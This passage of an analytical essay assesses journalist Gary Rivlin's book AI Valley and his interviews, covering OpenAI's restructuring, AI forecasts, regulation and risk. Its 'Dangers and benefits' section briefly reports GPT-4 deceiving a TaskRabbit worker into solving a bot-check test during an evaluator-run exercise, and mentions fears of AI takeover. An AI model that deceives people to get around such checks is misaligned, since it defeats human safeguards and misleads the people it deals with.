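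Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of stealing a charity. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, Free Press Journal (2026) reported.

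In October 2025, before the trial, OpenAI turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Investors now hold ordinary shares, with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit kept formal control and a large stake.

### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did

Rivlin gives two reasons for the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. One is that OpenAI was "hearing footsteps" from competitors and wanted its chatbot out before anybody else's. The other is Altman's argument that society should meet AI gradually. Altman said OpenAI could have built something far more advanced in private, but leaving the world "blissfully walking blindfolded along" would not have made the company a good neighbor. Rivlin finds some merit in this, saying that an early and fairly tame chatbot forced people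 to start thinking about the risks.

Both reasons supported the same decision, so we can't tell from the release which mattered more. Altman's argument supports showing the public a modest system, but it doesn't explain the hurry. It also leaves out the effect on competitors. If ChatGPT was a starter's pistol, as Rivlin says, it gave people an early look at AI but left them less time to prepare for the next version.

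### Whether the zoomers won

Hoffman sorts people by how fast they want AI to advance. Zoomers are in a hurry, bloomers want safeguards, and doomers think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. The label "doomer" is common and often unfriendly. In his summary, Rivlin presents the main contest as between zoomers and bloomers, and says that by early 2025 "it was clear the zoomers had won".

The labels describe what people want, which may be a poor guide to what they do. Hoffman, a self-described bloomer, backed two of the companies in the race. Rivlin also readily attributes motives to people. On *Fresh Air*, he said accelerationists talk about competing with China but their real agenda is to make billions, and eventually trillions, of dollars. That may be true of many of them, but he offered no evidence beyond their obvious financial interest.

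Rivlin's main evidence is the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where he says attention had shifted entirely from safety and ethics to profit and speed. The emphasis did change. Britain had called the first summit in the series, held in 2023, the AI Safety Summit, and France called its own the AI Action Summit. Vice President J.D. Vance told the audience that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

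Rivlin is less accurate when he describes the declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign as one on AI safety. Its title was *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, and safety was one item among several, including access to AI in poorer countries, transparency, jobs, energy use and market concentration. About sixty countries signed it, including China. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security, so its refusal is weak evidence that Britain had stopped caring about safety. President Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order the month before is better evidence for Rivlin, because that order had required developers to share safety test results with the government.

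The 2026 Pentagon agreement fits Rivlin's verdict, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence against it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and challenged its supply-chain designation in court. It had a lot to lose, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had at first declared that military contractors must stop using its Claude models. A company that cared only about making money would have had little reason to take that risk. Some people at rival companies supported Anthropic. Turner recounts that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a brief on its behalf. The rival companies did not take the same position. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said the agreement protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

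Hassabis, whose own conditions had failed to bind Google, has since asked for outside control. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a LessWrong post from 2026, describes his proposal for a standards body within the US government to oversee companies building the most advanced models. It would resemble FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

### Money or missing enforcement

Rivlin's explanation fits OpenAI best. Its founders gave up the pure nonprofit because they could not pay for compute without investors, who later obtained ordinary shares. Even there, the founders first wanted money in order to build AGI, a motive that Rivlin's phrase does not distinguish from building AGI for profit. At Google, the health division's absorption, the deleted list and the Pentagon agreement had several causes, including corporate consolidation, international rivalry and government pressure.

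No one outside the companies was able to enforce the broken promises. DeepMind's clause was an agreement with Google, its parent company. Google wrote its 2018 list alone and could delete it without anyone's consent. Employee protest had produced that list but no longer worked eight years later. OpenAI's board fired Altman but could not keep him out, and the donor who sued was too late. Anthropic did keep its limits when the Pentagon threatened it, but that depended on its leaders' willingness to accept considerable harm to the company.

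Turner's draft for Google would have added some of the missing enforcement. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would have checked that the military kept to the agreed limits. Google's AI staff would have learned from a yearly report if executives had overridden the internal review body. Google signed without these provisions, and Congress had passed no law that would have served the same purpose. Axios observed that week that without such a law, Pentagon contracts could remain open to loopholes, whatever limits the companies say they have set.

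## Rivlin's own views on hype, risk and regulation

Rivlin tells most of *AI Valley* through other people, but he gave his own opinions freely in interviews after it came out. The two fullest are his *Fresh Air* interview with Dave Davies on March 19, 2025, and Digital Disruption's *Pulitzer-Winning Journalist*, a podcast episode from around mid-2025. He thinks companies exaggerate what AI will do soon, while most people underrate what it will do within fifteen years. He also says the United States is wasting its chance to prepare.

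### Overhyped and underhyped

Rivlin compares AI with the internet, whose rise he covered from the mid-1990s. Investors at the time backed companies that had little idea how they would make money, and most of them failed. The internet still spread into almost everything, but it took 15 or 20 years. In his summary of the book, he expects AI to follow the same course, which would make it overhyped in the short run and underhyped in the long run. He told Digital Disruption that he learned this rule from the futurist Paul Saffo, in his second interview as a technology reporter. Saffo said the idea wasn't his own, and most people know it as Amara's law, after the forecaster Roy Amara.

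Rivlin attributes the hype to incentives. A startup that has taken billions of dollars has to say that AGI is near, and the tech giants have to justify their own spending. In El Podcast's *Are We Living in an AI Bubble?*, he says of the money, "A lot of it is going to go up in smoke." These incentives are a good reason to distrust companies' predictions, though a self-serving prediction can still come true.

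He also sees differences between the two booms, including that the public welcomed the internet but reacted to AI with fear. In the fall of 2025 he added that the dot-com companies had sold shares to the public, while the AI startups were still private, so professional investors would bear most of the losses. This last point became less reassuring when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

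Amara's law is hard to refute because it gives no dates. In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Will Rinehart offers a reason to expect the pattern it describes. He calls AI a potential general-purpose technology, one that could change many industries at once, and argues that friction and the costs of switching will slow its spread.

### Failed predictions and the Minsky story

Rivlin supports his caution with a history of predictions that came true decades late. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that by about 2000 computers would often pass for human in a short conversation. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected researchers to have substantially solved AI within a generation. Rivlin also says the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The well-known forecast came from two of them, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell,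 who published it in 1958. A computer beat the world champion in 1997.

He blames Minsky's attack on Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks for about half a century of the delay. Part of the attack was mathematical. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on networks with one layer of adjustable connections. In the simplest example, a single unit cannot fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on and stay silent otherwise. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results, and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. To fire for either input alone, it needs *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. To stay silent when both are off, it needs *t* ≥ 0. Then *a* + *b* > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

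Adding a layer solves the problem, but researchers had no widely known way to train such networks until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. By 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had trained a network to read handwritten postal codes. Minsky's influence can therefore explain perhaps 15 or 20 lean years, but not the wait from the late 1980s to 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of its basic methods dated from the 1980s, but its builders had more than a million labeled photographs and fast graphics chips, which earlier researchers had lacked.

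"Half a century" puts too much of the blame on Minsky, because nobody could have trained a modern language model on the computers of the 1970s. He may well have done real damage, since a better-funded field might have found backpropagation sooner. Rivlin knows that hardware mattered, since he discussed the growth of computing power on Newt Gingrich's podcast, according to Gingrich 360.

### How his own forecasts have fared

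In early 2025 Rivlin made four forecasts with rough dates. The first was that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, would not be booking flights or managing calendars by the end of the year. He was right about most people's habits, but the forecast was doubtful from the start if taken literally, because OpenAI's agent Operator, released that January, could attempt such tasks. Mills (2026), in *The hidden work (and sweat) powering AI productivity*, reports that the travel technology company Travelport was still preparing in October 2026 for assistants that buy travel, because bookings and refunds leave little room for mistakes. By then agents were already doing other kinds of shopping. That month KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) covered the cookware retailer Williams Sonoma's ban on AI shoppers.

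Rivlin's second forecast, that AI would not remake the workplace within twelve months, reached its deadline in spring 2026 and was also right for the economy as a whole. Few workers used AI regularly at the start. Pew Research Center's *Workers’ experience with AI chatbots in their jobs* (2025) found that only 16 percent of American workers used chatbots at work at least a few times a month. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and found that chatbots were widespread but had minimal economic impact. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before the period Rivlin was forecasting, but in February 2026 Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, still called AI's effect on productivity uncertain (*The AI Moment?*, 2026).

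The third forecast, that AI would not revolutionize the world within two years, runs until early 2027. It will probably hold for daily life, but it already looks wrong for pure mathematics. The fourth, that AI would bring large changes in medicine, education and research within 10 or 15 years, can't be judged before 2035.

Rivlin was less accurate about the business. He told Digital Disruption he feared that a giant company would inevitably buy OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither has been sold, and Anthropic is now a giant company itself.

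In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most people's forecasts were too low. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but even he predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

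Todd and Rivlin can both be right, because Todd's examples concern ability and revenue, while Rivlin's best forecasts concerned everyday use. But Rivlin's rule treats all short-run hype alike. People who expected AI to transform offices by 2026 were too optimistic, even though AI became much better at research mathematics than some had expected.

### The parrot that understands nothing

Rivlin told Davies that AI "seems to know everything, but it doesn't understand a thing". He compared it to a parrot that repeats words randomly, borrowing the phrase "stochastic parrot" from the linguist Emily Bender. She and her colleagues used the phrase in a 2021 paper to describe systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Rivlin's "randomly" is a poor paraphrase, because the probabilities depend on what the model has learned and on the text so far.

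He doesn't always stick to the comparison. Minutes later he told Davies that models have "deep understanding in a vast array of domains". He also praised the originality of a chatbot's explanation of Marx's economics in the form of a Taylor Swift song, but later told Digital Disruption that models' writing was derivative by definition.

Two mathematical results from 2026 show that AI models can do more than repeat what they have seen. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, is false in three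 or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute force. Nobody had found either result before, so the models could not have copied them.

Whether the models understand the mathematics depends on what understanding means. If it means being able to use ideas correctly on new problems, these results are strong evidence that they do. Bender has argued that meaning also requires a connection between words and the world, which text alone can't supply. The philosopher John Searle went further in 1980, imagining a man who follows rules for arranging Chinese characters and gives perfect answers without knowing any Chinese. If Searle is right, even a perfect performance can't prove understanding.

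Rivlin mainly uses the parrot comparison to argue that people should stay in charge because models lack the common sense of a five-year-old. Supporting that argument requires evidence of how often models make serious mistakes in a given job, not a theory of understanding. A model can be excellent at algebra and still unreliable at something else.

### Dangers and benefits

Rivlin tends to trace AI's dangers to the same abilities that make it useful. A system that can discover drugs could help someone engineer a pandemic, and one that writes a good wedding toast can write a convincing scam email. He imagines thieves using AI to steal a trillion dollars from the world's financial system before anybody notices, although he told Digital Disruption that he made this example up. He also worries about weapons, surveillance, job loss, and biased systems that help decide who gets a job interview or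 how long a criminal sentence should be.

He has less patience with fears of AI taking over, which he calls Hollywood-induced, though he allows that it might happen in the long run. Yet he told Davies that he was scared of models improving themselves in ways nobody understands, and that deception by AI was no longer theoretical. One of his examples was GPT-4, which got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help, to solve a test meant to keep bots out. Outside evaluators had set up that exercise and carried out steps for the model, so GPT-4 acted less independently than he makes it sound. Deception and self-improvement are still the main reasons people give for fearing a loss of control. Rivlin accepts both as present concerns but gives no reason for thinking a takeover is so far off.

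Rivlin most fears the concentration of power in a few hands. He objects to the Silicon Valley habit of letting "five smart guys" in a room decide everything, and would like historians and sociologists to help develop the models. He also worries about political power, noting that Elon Musk spent roughly $250 million on the 2024 election and the cryptocurrency industry about $200 million.

Rivlin expects AI to lead to better vaccines and treatments, and he thinks deaths from most cancers could fall sharply. He wants doctors to use AI to check their reading of scans. He suggests that for people with no doctor, a phone that can judge whether a child's rash is serious would be much better than nothing.

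Rivlin's favorite evidence on education is a chatbot trial in Nigeria in which, he says, students gained two years of learning in six weeks. The World Bank ran the trial in 2024 as an after-school program guided by teachers. Students gained about 0.3 standard deviations, which is a good result, but it equals nearly two years of learning only because students in such schools usually learn little in a year. The trial also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra teaching time.

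### Whether his views have moved

Rivlin grew more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs during 2025. In March he expected a "slow roll" rather than millions of jobs lost in a year. A few months later he feared AI would destroy more jobs than it created, though he admitted he had wrongly feared the same of the internet. He imagined a company with twenty report writers keeping only two or four. By the fall he said AI was probably already making it harder for new graduates to find work, and he asked where companies would find senior staff if they stopped hiring beginners.

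*The End of Work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, gives the usual reply that a job combines many tasks, including some for which a person must take responsibility, and that cheaper production often increases demand. More people make movie special effects now than before computers could generate them. But Rivlin's report writers would have become five to ten times as productive, so the company would need five to ten times as many reports to keep them all, which seems unlikely for internal reports.

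Rivlin's current views are harder to determine. The radio program *The John Batchelor Show* posted *Gary Rivlin — Multi-Part, Part Two* in August 2026, but this is probably a repeat. The show ran an eight-part interview about the book in April 2025, and the summary of the 2026 posting mentions no event after early 2025. The posting therefore can't show that his views have stayed the same.

### Cars, a pause and deliberate regulation

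When discussing regulation, Rivlin usually compares AI to the car, which brought freedom but also pollution and, in the United States, 30,000 to 40,000 deaths a year. People made cars safer with airbags and antilock brakes, and learned to make propeller planes safe before jets arrived. He wants the rules for AI to improve with the technology in the same way, which is partly why he was glad OpenAI released ChatGPT while it was still fairly harmless.

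Rivlin rejects a pause in AI development. In the 1990s he watched bookstores and media companies hope the web would go away, and he concluded that people must adapt to a technology they can't stop. But bookstores had no power to stop the web. The best-known call for a pause, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and governments to step in if the labs refused. A pause would be easier to enforce than a ban on websites would have been, because few companies can train such models and those companies depend on scarce chips.

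The car comparison also helps the case for a pause. Congress did not pass a national car safety law until 1966, after decades of deaths. Society could learn from crashes because each one killed only a few people. An engineered pandemic, which is on Rivlin's own list, might leave no chance to learn. Supporters of a pause still have to explain how they would bring in China and what conditions would allow training to resume.

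Rivlin wants "guardrails" without micromanagement, but his proposals are mostly general. The most specific is to restore the testing rules in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order. He says these required companies to hire outsiders to look for dangerous behavior before releasing a powerful model, and to share the results with the government, but the order did not require developers to hire outsiders. In the fall of 2025 he also spoke well of a California bill, probably the one covered in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. He mostly asks for a discussion about weapons and surveillance.

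Safety testing also wouldn't do much about Rivlin's greatest fear, that companies will hold too much power, because a company can pass every test and still be too powerful. He comes closest to suggesting a remedy when he approves of the attention to Google's data in its antitrust case, since rivals can't easily match what Google has collected.

Others have been more specific about jobs. The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar's office also published, proposes taxing AI to fund a mass employment program. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls the year's many proposals "a soup, not a plan", but they are at least the public debate that Rivlin had complained was missing. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) supports Rivlin's call to prepare, arguing that the case for acting now doesn't depend on knowing which forecast is right.

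Critics of regulation make a different argument about timing. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that most governance proposals were premature. He takes seriously the chance that superintelligence is coming soon, but prefers technical defenses and private oversight to heavy rules. His point is strong against detailed laws, which may lock in a focus on the wrong problem, but weaker against reporting requirements, which would give lawmakers better information before they write anything stricter.

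The other common objection to regulation concerns China. In *The AI Trilemma*, an episode of the podcast The Spillover, Sebastian Mallaby argues that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and preserve innovation, and that these aims partly conflict. Rivlin often responds by questioning the motives of people who invoke China, which doesn't address their argument. His better answer is that safety standards made people more willing to use cars and railroads. If he is right, some rules could speed up the adoption of AI.

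How much a rule would slow American companies depends on what it lets the government do. Reporting tests that a company already runs takes little time, but a government power to block releases could delay them by months. Rivlin has favored the lighter kind of rule. In the fall of 2025, he said it made sense for Biden's order to require openness without forbidding a release. Such a rule would barely slow American companies in a race with China, but it would also let a company release a model that had done badly in its tests.
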